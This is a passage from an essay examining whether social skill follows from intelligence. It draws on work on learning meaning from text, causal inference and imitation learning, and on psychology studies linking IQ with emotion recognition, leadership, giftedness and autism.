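The premise also has a problem, because some text records what other text means or does. Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on all the Java programs on GitHub, without their inputs or outputs, and say it could not learn to run a program. Colleagues pointed out that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which state what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller accept that these tests would give a learner partial access to meaning if it could recognise them. Ordinary prose can offer similar evidence, since a novel may report what a character said, what she meant by it and what happened next. The argument remains controversial, and Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, recommends that students work through the counter-arguments.

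### Meaning that the words leave open

Cheng and Cotterell replace the thought experiment with a calculation. They ask how often a listener who has only a speaker's words could work out what the speaker meant, even after learning from unlimited text. Let M be the intended meaning, U the utterance and C the context. They measure uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The uncertainty about the meaning that remains once the listener has the words is H(M|U), and it has two parts:

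H(M|U) = H(M|U,C) + I(M;C|U)

H(M|U,C) is the uncertainty that remains given both the words and the context. I(M;C|U) is the uncertainty that the context would remove for someone who had only the words. Cheng and Cotterell assume that people usually understand each other, so H(M|U,C) is small and context removes most of the uncertainty that the words leave.

Suppose a woman texts her husband, "It's fine, go without me." She may not mind, she may be tired, she may be angry, or she may want him to offer to stay. If the words leave one bit of uncertainty among these four meanings, the probability *p* that he guesses correctly has a ceiling:

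*p* ≤ 1 − [H(M|U) − H₂(*p*)] / log₂(|M| − 1)

Here |M| is the number of possible meanings, and H₂(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) is the uncertainty about whether his guess is right. Because *p* appears on both sides, we have to find the ceiling numerically. At *p* = 0.81, H₂(*p*) is about 0.70, so the right-hand side is 1 − 0.30/1.585, which is also about 0.81. He therefore cannot expect to be right more than about 81% of the time, and he can reach that ceiling only if one meaning has a probability of 81% and the other three share the rest equally. If the one bit of uncertainty came from an even split between two meanings, he would be right half the time at best.

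The ceiling disappears if he has enough context. Perhaps she told him an hour earlier that she had been looking forward to the evening all week. If that settles what she meant, H(M|U,C) is zero and he can be right every time. Cheng and Cotterell count everything apart from the current utterance as context, including the earlier conversation. A chatbot that can read the whole exchange therefore has part of the context, so the ceiling for the isolated message doesn't apply to it. Even a couples therapist with thirty years of practice could not beat 81% from that message alone, because neither practice nor intelligence can recover information that the message doesn't contain.

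Cheng and Cotterell tested the theory on about 905,000 lines from Chinese television subtitles. Mandarin speakers can leave out a pronoun when the situation makes it obvious, as they did in about a fifth of the lines. The task was to identify which of 12 pronouns the speaker intended from the line alone. A simple rule that copied the pronoun if there was one and otherwise guessed "I" scored 85%. Six language and vision-language models did little better, and all stayed under the predicted ceiling of about 93%. In another test, people had described one of three colour chips to a partner. Models given the description but not the chips again stayed under the ceiling. The models' small gain over the simple rule is more informative than their staying under the ceiling, which a valid theorem guarantees. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, and larger ones might come closer to the ceiling.

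The ceiling applies to the meaning of particular utterances, so a system could still learn from novels that "it's fine" often hides annoyance. The analysis also covers only a single one-way message. In a real exchange, the husband could ask "Are you sure?" and learn something from her answer. Social skill includes knowing when to ask, and the theorem doesn't cover how anyone learns that.

### Watching people and influencing them

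The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels, which roughly correspond to seeing, doing and imagining. For a shop manager, a question about seeing is how often customers return after he has apologised to them. A question about doing is how many would return if he apologised to everyone, and a question about imagining is whether a customer who left for good would have stayed if he had kept quiet. Pearl (2018) lists seven tasks that he believes systems cannot do if they learn only associations.

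Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, proved that observations alone never settle every question about doing. For any system of causes, there is another that would produce exactly the same observations but respond differently to some action. They give an example with a medical treatment, and the same numbers work for apologies. Suppose a shop has four equally common kinds of customer:

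| Customer | Does the manager apologise? | Does the customer return? | Would an apology bring the customer back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal, complains loudly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lost for good, complains loudly | Yes | No | No |
| Loyal, complains quietly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hurt, complains quietly | No | No | Yes |

Suppose a shop manager withholds apologies from the only customers they would win back. His records could show that half the customers who received an apology returned, and so did half of those who didn't, even though three quarters would return if he apologised to everyone. Another shop, where the manager apologises at random and apologies have no effect, could have exactly the same records, but only half its customers would return whatever he did. Nobody, however intelligent, could tell the two shops apart from these records. Bareinboim and colleagues add that neither more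 computing power nor more data of the same kind would help.

This limit applies to a reader who knows nothing about the causes at work. If she learns that the manager tossed a coin to decide when to apologise, she can rule out the shop in the table. Researchers often assume that effects don't cancel each other out exactly. If she assumed this too, she would conclude that apologies do nothing, which would be wrong if the table described the real shop. Much research on causal inference, including *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026), works out when knowing what influences what is enough to calculate an action's effects from observations. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) studies models that fit the same history but predict different results from interventions, and measures how far one must go beyond the observations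 to settle which prediction is right. A well-read system would know a great deal about why managers apologise and why customers leave, so it could reject many possible explanations as implausible.

Text also contains more than observations in Pearl's sense, because people write about what they tried and what happened. A salesman's memoir may describe cutting a price and losing the sale anyway, and journals publish randomised trials of apologies and requests. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), by Andrew Lampinen and colleagues, showed that a system can learn how to experiment without having experimented. The researchers trained agents to imitate an expert that tested which things affected which and then used the results. The agents could then investigate new causal relationships. Language models could do something similar after seeing a few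 examples, especially when the examples included explanations. The researchers don't claim that this is as good as learning by acting, and the agents still had to run their own experiments when they met a new problem. This fits the claim that intelligence reduces the need for practice better than the claim that it removes the need.

Reports of other people's attempts are imperfect evidence. People tend to write down their successes, and they usually apologise or bargain when they expect it to work. The effect may also depend on who is speaking. A customer who forgives an embarrassed manager might feel insulted by the same apology from a machine. A developer can avoid these problems by training a model on whether its own messages changed people's minds, but that training is a form of practice.

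Practice is also limited, because it doesn't reveal why a particular attempt failed. A perfect trial could show that apologies make no difference on average, but not whether one particular customer left because of an apology. Bareinboim and colleagues describe two models that predict the same results for every observation and experiment. In one, a patient who was treated and died would certainly have died without treatment too. In the other, the patient would certainly have lived without it. An experienced manager who says, "I lost her when I said sorry," is therefore relying on a theory about her, and a better reasoner might draw a better lesson from the same failure.

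### Copying an expert

A machine might avoid the problem of cause and effect by copying what skilled people do. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell studied the risks of this in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Their learner studies recordings of an expert and tries to choose the action the expert would take in each situation. Suppose it chooses wrongly 1% of the time in the situations the expert encounters, the task has 50 steps, and each bad step carries a penalty of at most one unit. A single mistake may put the learner in a situation the expert never encountered, where it has nothing to copy and may go wrong at every remaining step.

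A mistake on the first step could therefore lead to a loss of 50 units, a mistake on the second to a loss of 49, and so on. Weighting each loss by its 1% probability and adding them gives 0.01 × (50 + 49 + … + 1) = 12.75 units. The classic bound, ε*T*² for an error rate of ε and a task of *T* steps, is simpler and looser. Here it gives 0.01 × 50² = 25 units. Both figures grow roughly with the square of the task's length, so doubling the length of a conversation could quadruple the loss.

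Correction prevents much of this. In a method that Ross and Bagnell published with Geoffrey Gordon in 2011, the learner attempts the task, and the expert then labels what it should have done in the situations it reached. If the learner still errs 1% of the time in those situations, its total loss grows only in proportion to the length of the task. For a 50-step task, the loss is about 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 units, multiplied by a constant that reflects how hard it is to recover from one mistake. Transcripts of a superb mediator, for instance, may never show how to recover from insulting one of the parties, because she doesn't insult people. A trainee who insults someone in a rehearsal can learn what to do next.

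In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra showed that the gap between copying and correction can be much smaller. They studied learners that copy recordings using the logarithmic score, the kind of score developers use in pre-training. If the total possible penalty for mistakes is limited and the expert's behaviour is not too complicated to learn, the number of recordings needed does not have to grow with the length of the task. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, copying can also keep the total penalty growing only in proportion to the task's length, which researchers had previously shown only for learners that receive correction. Foster and his colleagues also found that correction is not guaranteed to improve on this without further assumptions about the behaviour to be learned.

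The two results are compatible. Ross and Bagnell assume a fixed error rate at each step and work out how badly the learner could perform. Foster and his colleagues work out how many recordings would make it unlikely that the learner departs from the expert at all. Their guarantee holds only if the learner can represent the expert's behaviour using the information it has. This is doubtful for live social skills, because a transcript of a negotiation omits the frown that made the expert change course.

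The classic bound may also be too pessimistic about conversation. It allows for a mistake that ruins everything afterwards, but people often forgive a clumsy remark. The text used to train language models also includes many people who are bad at conversation, with their quarrels and their failed and successful apologies. A model trained on it has more relevant examples to draw on after a mistake than one trained only on experts. The worst case is more realistic when a single error ends the relationship, as when a fraudster makes his victim suspicious.

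### Many laws that fit the same frames

Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* argues that a good enough reasoner needs far less data than people suppose. In the story, the average IQ on Earth is 140, and stars begin to brighten and dim in a pattern that carries one bit per second. About four million bits arrive in six weeks and form a kind of picture, and another picture arrives every ten years. Between pictures, people work out the physics of the world that sent them. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

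A computational physicist who blogs under the name titotal replied in 2023 that many different laws would fit the same three frames. In Newton's theory, all masses attract each other, but on video two apples fall side by side without visibly moving closer together. The attraction between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart is about three trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, billions of times as much. The frames would fit equally well if the ground pulled on everything with a constant force, or if the camera were in an accelerating spaceship. To favour Newton's theory, the machine would have to assume that an enormous mass lay somewhere out of view. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and a cage to keep out the wind.

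titotal included two pictures, of an apple and some grass, and asked readers how a machine might derive general relativity from them. He then revealed that both were computer graphics, made with software that used neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's.

The two writers disagree less than they seem to, because thinking of a hypothesis is different from confirming it. Yudkowsky claims only that the machine would have general relativity in mind, whereas titotal mainly attacks the idea that it would consider the theory likely. He acknowledges that the passage can be read in the weaker way. Bayes' rule shows why the difference matters. For two hypotheses A and B and some data D,

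P(A|D) / P(B|D) = [P(D|A) / P(D|B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

The left side is how much more probable A is than B after seeing the data. If both hypotheses predict the three frames equally well, the fraction in square brackets that involves D equals 1, and the frames don't change the comparison. The machine could still prefer one hypothesis because it is simpler, but that preference would not come from the frames. Yudkowsky accepts this principle, writing that a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with, and that one more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. Four million bits could in theory distinguish between an enormous number of hypotheses, but only if those hypotheses make different predictions about the bits. titotal compares irrelevant data to a photograph taken with the lens cap on, which a better camera would not improve.

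The humans in the story also get more interaction than its moral suggests. Once they can reply, they spend thirty of the aliens' minutes learning about the aliens' psychology and persuading them to grant internet access. They then read the aliens' physics papers and learn from the aliens' experiments. Thirty minutes is some practice, though very little, and the humans have aeons to think about each answer.

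The same distinction applies to dealing with people. Suppose a consultant's client has stopped replying, and she can think of 16 equally likely explanations. A less imaginative colleague might have thought of three and missed the right one, so intelligence helps before any evidence arrives. But more thought alone won't tell her which of the 16 is true. Testing them one at a time with yes-or-no questions could take 15 answers, but she needs only four if each question rules out half of the remaining explanations. By Yudkowsky's rule, she can't expect to need fewer unless something she has read or experienced gives her reason to think some explanations are more likely than others.

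## How closely intelligence and social skill go together

If the by-product claim is true, people who reason well should also deal well with others. Psychologists test this in ordinary people by measuring both abilities in the same group and calculating the correlation between them, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. Most of the correlations below are positive but small. "Intelligence" here means narrow intelligence.

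### Reading emotions from faces and voices

Many of the studies use tests of emotion recognition. Schlegel, Witmer and Rammsayer (2017), in *Intelligence and Sensory Sensitivity as Predictors of Emotion Recognition Ability*, tested 214 people aged 18 to 30, most of them university students. The participants watched 42 clips, each under four seconds long, of an actor speaking a sentence in an invented language, and chose which of 14 emotions the actor meant to express. They also solved shape puzzles that measured intelligence. The correlation between the two scores was 0.26 after allowing for gender. People who were better at telling which of two flashes of light lasted longer also did better on the clips. Schlegel and colleagues suggest that sharp senses help people notice small facial movements, and that intelligence then helps them match those movements to what they know about emotions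 and find the right word.

When researchers later pooled 471 results from 133 samples, the average correlation between intelligence and emotion recognition was 0.19. It was about the same for reasoning, memory, acquired knowledge and mental speed, but school achievement, such as SAT scores, was unrelated to emotion recognition. Children show a similar link. In *Age, gender, and puberty influence the development of facial emotion recognition*, Lawrence, Campbell and Skuse (2015) asked London pupils aged 6 to 16 to label the emotions in 60 photographs of faces, and found a correlation of 0.31 with IQ.

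*The structure of multi-modal emotion recognition ability*, by Connolly, Lefevre and colleagues, reports a much higher correlation of 0.55. Errors in the tests would explain only a little of the gap. Imperfect tests understate a correlation, and the usual correction divides it by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. The tests that Schlegel and colleagues used have reliabilities of about 0.80 and 0.92, so their 0.26 becomes 0.26 / √(0.80 × 0.92), or about 0.30. The 0.55 also comes from a conference abstract, which is weaker evidence than an average over 133 samples.

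In *Emotion Perception in Members of Norwegian Mensa*, Egeland (2019) compared 63 Mensa members at a national meeting with 101 school pupils and government employees. Mensa admits only people who score in the top 2% on an intelligence test. Both groups watched 22 clips of walkers, visible only as points of light, who acted angry, happy, sad, fearful or neutral. The Mensa members averaged 0.857 out of a possible 1, against 0.816 for the others. Among the individual emotions, the groups differed clearly only on anger.

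Egeland also checked whether Mensa contained a subgroup with autistic difficulties, who would have scored far below the other members and widened the spread of scores. The spread was slightly narrower than in the comparison group, though the difference could easily be chance. This is a weak check, because two or three such people among 63 would hardly have affected the spread, and members who attend a national meeting may be more sociable than those who don't. The test also gives full marks for answering as most Norwegians do, so it can't identify people who read emotions better than the majority.

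### What a modest correlation allows

Suppose intelligence and social skill are both normally distributed and have a correlation of *r* = 0.3. People who are *z* standard deviations above average in intelligence will then be, on average, *r* × *z* standard deviations above average in social skill. One standard deviation on an IQ test is 15 points, so an IQ of 145 is three standard deviations above average. People with that IQ will, on average, be 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 standard deviations above average in social skill, which is better than about 82% of the population.

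But people with the same IQ still differ in social skill, with a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*²), or about 0.95. To be worse than the average person, someone in this group has to fall 0.9/0.95 = 0.94 of these standard deviations below the group's own average. About 17% of them do. The results for other correlations are as follows:

| Correlation | Average social skill at IQ 145 (standard deviations above the mean) | Share at IQ 145 with below-average social skill | How often the cleverer of two random people is also the more socially skilled |
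|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 0.57 | 28% | 56% |
| 0.30 | 0.90 | 17% | 60% |
| 0.55 | 1.65 | 2% | 69% |

If the true correlation between intelligence and social skill is 0.3, about one genius in six is worse than average with people. Someone who knows a few geniuses may well have met one like this, so the existence of socially inept professors is compatible with a positive correlation.

Conversely, with a correlation of 0.3, people three standard deviations above average in social skill have an average IQ of only 113 or 114. About 1.4% of them have an IQ of 145 or more, ten times the share in the general population but still very few. Critics are right that few of the most charismatic people are brilliant at abstract reasoning, but we would expect this even if intelligence improved the social skills of everyone who had it.

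The Mensa result is close to what a correlation of 0.19 implies. People in the top 2% for intelligence average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, so with that correlation they should be about 0.46 standard deviations above average at recognising emotions. The gap Egeland found works out at about 0.42 before adjusting for age and gender.

### Whether the tests measure social skill

These figures matter for social competence only if people who label emotions well in a test also get on well with others. Hendel and Brysbaert (2026), in *On the Construct Validity of Performance-Based Emotion Recognition Tests*, found no sign that they do. They gave 227 adults aged 30 to 60 four emotion recognition tests and tests of vocabulary and general knowledge. In one of the emotion tests, for example, participants judged how Eve is likely to feel when an irritating neighbour moves away (relieved).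 Participants also answered questionnaires about their empathy, friendships, loneliness and confidence in company, and chose the job they would prefer from each of various pairs.

People who did well on one emotion test tended to do well on the others, and also on vocabulary and general knowledge. The scores were so closely linked that, in several of the analyses, the two kinds of test did not clearly separate. A test of how many authors' names people recognised also fell into the same group. But the emotion scores had almost no relation to how well people said they got on with others, or to whether they preferred jobs that involve people. On a short version of the acted-clip test used by Schlegel's team, high scorers tended to describe themselves as less socially confident, with a correlation of −0.30.

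If Hendel and Brysbaert are right, much of the link between IQ and emotion recognition arises because the tests measure similar abilities. That part of the link would show only that intelligent people are good at answering questions about feelings. The researchers suggest that the emotion tests may be artificially hard, because their designers show only the eyes, or a few seconds of film, so that people will make mistakes. In ordinary life people usually make their feelings plainer, so being slightly better at recognizing them may add little, and how one responds matters more.

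The study's main weakness is that it measured social functioning only by self-report, and people may be poor judges of their own social skill. An earlier analysis of 85 studies found a correlation of only 0.10 between how well people say they read others and how well they do on tests. Hendel and Brysbaert reply that for poor self-judgment to explain their results, people who say they are lonely would have to be wrong about that. This is a fair reply about loneliness but not about influence, because someone may feel at ease in meetings without noticing that nobody takes their advice. Hendel and Brysbaert also acknowledge that their method may have produced some of the pattern, since scores on tests with right answers may correlate merely because they all come from tests.

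Records of behaviour would avoid both problems, but few exist. Hendel and Brysbaert describe a study in which police officers judged emotions in body-camera footage. Officers who scored higher had used force less often over 18 months, but the link was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for shifts and precincts. The officers also did not take an intelligence test. Schlegel and colleagues cite reviews that link emotion recognition to better relationships and higher ratings from supervisors. Because vocabulary could explain such links, Hendel and Brysbaert recommend that researchers always give a vocabulary test as well. Until more researchers do so, the correlations with emotion recognition are weak evidence for the by-product claim.

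### Gifted children among their classmates

Tourreix, Besançon and Gonthier (2023), in *Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents*, reviewed studies of gifted young people, usually defined by an IQ of at least 130. Classmates can judge a child's social skill from years of daily contact, and when researchers asked them whom they liked most and least, they named gifted children among the most liked at least as often as other children. In the same studies, more of the gifted children were popular than rejected. Parents and teachers mostly gave similar reports. The review excluded studies of gifted children who also had a diagnosis such as autism, so it provides little evidence about the children most likely to struggle.

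The evidence is less consistent for children with IQs of 145 or more. Some researchers report that they are less popular, and one has proposed that there is a "socially optimal intelligence", above which a child has too little in common with classmates. Others find no such effect. In one study, only a minority of highly gifted children had serious trouble making friends, though the share may have been larger than among other children. The calculation above instead predicts that a smaller share of them should be below average. If the finding is correct, either the relation between intelligence and social skill reverses at very high IQs or friendship depends on shared interests as well as skill.

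The gap between tests and self-descriptions also appears among adolescents. In a study of 83 gifted adolescents and 125 others, the gifted group scored 0.39 standard deviations higher on tests of emotional intelligence, the ability to perceive, understand and manage emotions. But they scored 0.57 standard deviations lower on a questionnaire about their own emotional abilities. They may have judged themselves too harshly, or their vocabulary may have raised their test scores.

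Tourreix and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.33 between general intelligence and emotional intelligence. They call the latter "trait" emotional intelligence, which is measured with questionnaires in which people describe themselves. This label is probably a mistake, because they cite the figure while discussing ability tests and then conclude that such tests are more closely linked to intelligence than questionnaires are. If so, 0.33 is a correlation between two sets of test scores, and Hendel and Brysbaert's objection applies to it as well.

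### Leadership

Leading a group depends on how other people respond, so it is closer to social competence than labelling photographs is. *Intelligence and leadership* (Judge, Colbert and Ilies, 2004) concluded that the link between intelligence and leadership was considerably weaker than researchers had thought. It pools 151 samples and gives a correlation of 0.21, or 0.27 after a correction for range restriction. The correction is needed because people who become leaders differ less in intelligence than the population does, which lowers the correlation among them. The standard formula gives about this increase if leaders' IQs are spread three quarters as widely as everyone else's.

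The correlation was about the same whether the researchers used objective measures of leadership or other people's impressions. It was higher when people rated how intelligent a leader seemed than when the leader took a written test. One explanation is that people expect leaders to be clever and so assume successful ones are. Judge and his colleagues also found support for cognitive resource theory, which holds that stress can keep leaders from using their intelligence well. This is relevant to social skill because dealing with people in real time can be stressful.

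Judge gives more weight to personality than to intelligence. In the University of Florida's *In Picking Leaders, Intelligence Secondary To Personality, UF Study Shows* (2004), he says that Ronald Reagan and Bill Clinton were very different leaders but were both charismatic, partly because both were extraverts. This doesn't show that charisma comes from temperament alone, because extraverts seek out company, and by middle age an extravert has probably had far more practice with people than an equally intelligent introvert.

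The British Psychological Society reports that John Antonakis and colleagues gave a short intelligence test to 379 mid-level leaders in private companies, mostly in Europe. They found evidence that intelligence may help leaders up to a point, but that too much can make them less effective. The leaders' average IQ was 111. Even if their scores had varied as much as the general population's, only about 40 would have had an IQ above 130, so the study provides little evidence about the very top of the range.

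Selection can also distort the apparent relationship between intelligence and social skill. Tourreix and colleagues describe a study of 234 high-school students at an American summer camp for the gifted, who scored well above the norm on leadership. Within the group, however, students with higher SAT scores had slightly lower leadership scores. Intelligence may have got in the way of leadership, but the way the camp chose its students could be a simpler explanation. If a camp accepts some students for their marks and others for their promise as leaders, those with higher marks will tend to show less leadership among the students it accepts, even if the two qualities go together among all applicants. Employers and universities also select people, so someone who mostly knows professors may misjudge how intelligence and social skill are related.

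Leadership also involves planning and technical judgement, so a correlation of 0.27 could arise even if intelligence did not help people deal with others. Sales and negotiation come closer to measuring social skill, because a researcher can count the contracts signed or record the price obtained. A supervisor's rating of a salesman is less useful, since the supervisor may rate him highly for sounding clever.

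### Why the correlations do not extend to a superhuman mind

Nobody has data on how social skill changes beyond the highest human IQ scores, so the line can't be reliably extended past them. If three standard deviations of intelligence always brought 0.9 of social skill, Bostrom's imaginary AI with an IQ of 6,455 would have social skill 127 standard deviations above the human average. That figure has no clear meaning, because an IQ score measures where someone stands among other people. The disputed findings on leaders and highly gifted children raise the possibility that the line bends even within the human range.

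The human correlation may also have causes that a machine would lack. A well-nourished child who sleeps enough and attends a good school may do better both at puzzles and with classmates, without either ability producing the other. Nearly everyone's brain also has specialised abilities for dealing with people, some of which vary independently of general intelligence. Connolly and colleagues found that intelligence predicted how well people recognised emotions but not how well they recognised faces. A developer could build a system that reasons superbly but has none of these abilities, or the reverse.

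Sceptics can't infer much from the small correlations either, because these describe only differences among humans, who all have roughly the same kind of brain. A much larger difference in intelligence, like the one between people and mice, could still have a large effect.

None of these studies measured how much people had practised. In Lawrence's study, six-year-olds recognised about 40% of fearful faces and sixteen-year-olds about 76%. During those ten years children see many faces, learn new words and mature, and the study can't separate these causes. Schlegel and colleagues think intelligence may help people build up knowledge of emotions throughout childhood. If so, clever children learn more from each encounter and so need less practice. But they might also get more encounters, because adults put them in charge of groups or classmates like them.

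Differences in practice could hide an effect of intelligence as easily as exaggerate one. Suppose a girl learns 30% more than her classmates from each hour spent with other children, but spends 25% less time with them because she likes reading. She would do 1.30 × 0.75 = 0.975 times as much social learning, and so look slightly worse than average despite learning faster.

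## Highly intelligent people with marked social difficulties

Intelligence and social skill have only a weak positive correlation, so people can reason very well and still deal badly with others. Clinicians have studied two such groups closely. Autistic people without an intellectual disability often have trouble socially from childhood, even when their IQs are high. Some patients with damage to the front of the brain managed well until an injury or a tumour, then lost jobs, money and marriages while still scoring well on IQ tests.

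### IQ and everyday life in autism

Psychiatrists diagnose autism when someone has had difficulty with social communication since early childhood, together with repetitive behaviour or unusually narrow interests. Researchers often use the Vineland Adaptive Behavior Scales to measure how autistic people manage from day to day. *Comparison of Adaptive Behavior Measures for Children with HFASDs* (Lopata, Smith and colleagues, 2013) describes how the version for parents and carers works. Each item names a behaviour, which earns two points if the person usually does it, one if they do it sometimes or only in part, and none otherwise. The items cover communication, daily living skills such as self-care, and socialization, which includes relationships, leisure and coping. The average score at any age is 100 and the standard deviation is 15, so researchers can compare the scores with IQs. Because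 the scale records habits, someone who could chat to a neighbour but never does will score badly.

*Investigating the factors underlying adaptive functioning in autism* (Tillmann, San José Cáceres and colleagues, 2019) covers 417 autistic people aged 6 to 31 in the European project EU-AIMS. Their average IQ was 97, close to that of the general population. Their average Vineland socialization score was 70, which about 98% of people their age would exceed. Of the 369 participants with both an IQ and an overall Vineland score, 71% had a Vineland score at least 15 points below their IQ, and their average gap was 35 points.

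If IQ and Vineland scores had a correlation of 0.3 in the general population, about 20% of people would have a Vineland score at least 15 points below their IQ. Someone with an IQ of 130 would score only 109 on average. A rate of 71% is far above what this correlation would produce, but a clever child's gap may not be unusual. The pattern is not an artefact of the Vineland, because Lopata and colleagues found gaps in 50 autistic children on that scale and on two other questionnaires.

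Alissa Doobay and her colleagues made a fairer comparison for high IQs, between gifted children with and without autism. *From High Intellectual Potential to Asperger Syndrome* (Boschi, Planche and colleagues, 2016) describes the results. All 81 children had scored 130 or more on tests of reasoning, and 40 had been diagnosed with autism. The two groups had similar IQ profiles, except that the autistic children worked more slowly. On the Vineland, the children without autism scored slightly above average overall and well above average for communication. The autistic children scored just below average for communication and daily living, but significantly below average for socialization.

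This comparison is partly circular, since clinicians had sorted the children by their social difficulties. But it shows that children can reason better than about 98% of their peers and still struggle socially. Their difficulties may also be easy to miss. According to *Behavioral and Socio-Emotional Disorders in Intellectual Giftedness*, teachers rated the autistic children's problems as less severe than parents did. Doobay's team suggested that adults may take a gifted child's preference for adult company as a sign of maturity.

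Some gifted children without an autism diagnosis also have social difficulties. Boschi and colleagues also describe a French study of 35 gifted children. Those whose families had sought help for emotional or behavioural problems scored about one standard deviation below average for socialization, while the others scored in the average range. French clinicians may diagnose autism more narrowly than clinicians elsewhere, so some of these children might have received the diagnosis in another country.

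Intelligence still helps autistic people. Tillmann and colleagues found correlations of 0.38 to 0.53 between IQ and Vineland scores. The wide range of IQs in their sample, from 40 to 148, probably raised these correlations, and the benefit seemed to shrink at higher IQs. They also found that the gap between IQ and everyday functioning grows with IQ, but this is largely arithmetic, since the gap has to widen if each extra IQ point brings less than one extra Vineland point.

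Yon-Hernández, Canal-Bedia and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Executive functions in daily living skills* that high IQ goes with poor everyday skills in autism. Their 24 autistic participants had an average IQ of 108 but scored only 70 for daily living skills, while people without autism scored 97. This confirms the gap between IQ and everyday skills, but the study is too small to be a good guide to whether a higher IQ helps.

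The gap was also somewhat larger in adults (33 points) than in children (28 points). The Vineland compares people with others of their own age, so a teenager's score can fall without any loss of skills if his classmates learn faster than he does. However, Tillmann and colleagues tested each person only once, so the adults may have differed from the children in ways other than age.

### Reasoning in place of intuition

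Young autistic children often fail false-belief tasks that other children their age pass. Many autistic adults with average or higher IQs pass them. *Prior Knowledge, Episodic Control and Theory of Mind in Autism* treats this as a puzzle for the view that autism is an impairment of theory of mind. One possible answer is that these adults work out by reasoning what other people grasp without trying.

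*Social cognitive impairment and autism* describes a 2009 study in which Atsushi Senju, Victoria Southgate, Sarah White and Uta Frith tested this by tracking people's eyes during a film. A puppet puts a ball in one of two boxes while a woman watches. A phone rings behind her and she turns round. While her back is turned, the puppet moves the ball to the other box, then takes it out and leaves. Since the ball is gone, it can't draw the viewer's eyes to the wrong box. When the woman turns back, she should reach for the first box, because she believes the ball is still there.

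Non-autistic adults tended to look at the first box before she moved. Adults with Asperger syndrome, a former diagnosis for autism without intellectual disability or delayed speech, did not. Yet they correctly answered researchers' questions about false beliefs. They could evidently reason about what a mistaken person would do, but did not anticipate it without being asked.

Later work supports the finding but makes its importance less certain. Wu, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Do autistic adults spontaneously reason about belief?*, added several controls and again found that autistic and non-autistic adults did equally well when asked directly, but that the autistic adults did not look ahead to where a mistaken person would act. However, Onda, Ichwansyah and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous theory of mind in autism*, point out that some researchers have failed to find spontaneous tracking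 of beliefs even in non-autistic adults.

Gliga, Senju and colleagues (2013), in *Spontaneous Belief Attribution in Younger Siblings of Children on the Autism Spectrum*, gave a gaze test to three-year-olds with autistic siblings. As a group, these children differed from other children, whether or not they turned out to be autistic. A child can therefore do poorly on this test without having the social difficulties that lead to a diagnosis.

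If reasoning can replace intuition, autistic people who reason better should do better socially. *Good social skills despite poor theory of mind* (Livingston, Colvert and colleagues, 2018) tested this in 136 adolescents with autism or milder autistic traits. To measure theory of mind, the researchers showed the adolescents short films in which one triangle tries to influence what another thinks or feels, and asked them to describe what was happening. A trained examiner assessed each adolescent's social behaviour by observing them in a structured one-to-one session.

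Of the 82 who did poorly on the films, 42 still behaved fairly well in the session. Livingston and colleagues call them high compensators because they had apparently found another way to manage. For example, someone who can't tell a joke from a lie might adopt the rule that an untrue statement is probably a joke if the speaker is laughing. The other 40, called low compensators, had marked social difficulties.

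| Average | High compensators | Low compensators |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal IQ | 93 | 84 |
| Non-verbal IQ | 98 | 89 |
| Executive function (out of 100) | 83 | 75 |
| Anxiety, by own report (out of 108) | 31 | 23 |
| Anxiety, by parents' report (out of 108) | 27 | 24 |

Among adolescents who did well on the films, those with good and poor social behaviour hardly differed in verbal IQ or executive function (the ability to plan, hold back impulses and switch between tasks), as one would expect if these abilities matter most to people who lack the intuition. The difference in non-verbal IQ was not statistically significant in either comparison.

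The study has several weaknesses. Livingston and colleagues counted anyone at or below the median for non-autistic adolescents as having poor theory of mind, so about half of those non-autistic adolescents would have qualified. The session was also quiet and predictable, and a rule about jokes that worked there might fail in a noisy canteen. However, parents did report fewer everyday social symptoms in the high compensators. More fundamentally, the high compensators' average verbal IQ was below the population average of 100, so the results suggest that moderate reasoning ability helps but provide little evidence about exceptional ability.

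Compensation may also increase anxiety. The high compensators reported more anxiety, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance and their parents had not clearly noticed it. This may be because reasoning through every conversation is exhausting, or because anxious teenagers try harder to fit in.

Evidence from young children is mixed. *Developmental Skills Moderate the Association Between Core Autism Features and Adaptive Behaviour* reports that early social difficulties predicted poor everyday functioning only in children whose general development was far behind. The other children may have compensated for their difficulties. But an earlier study of nine-year-olds linked autistic features to poorer functioning only in children with IQs above 80.

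Reasoning also takes time, which conversation often doesn't allow. Otsuka, Uono and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion Perception Mediates the Predictive Relationship Between Verbal Ability and Functional Outcome*, asked 41 autistic adults, with an average IQ of 109, and 21 non-autistic adults to name the emotions in photographs of faces. When each face stayed on the screen for two seconds, the autistic adults got 71% right and the others 73%, a difference that could easily be chance. When each face appeared for a twentieth of a second, the scores fell to 46% and 51%. The autistic adults who took no psychiatric medication, and whose IQs closely matched those of the comparison group, got only 42% right at the shorter duration.

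The autistic adults could see the faces well enough, since nearly everyone could tell which of two faces had just been flashed. But they also scored lower than the comparison group (60% correct against 68%) when judging what someone was thinking or feeling from a photograph of the eyes, so speed is not the whole explanation.

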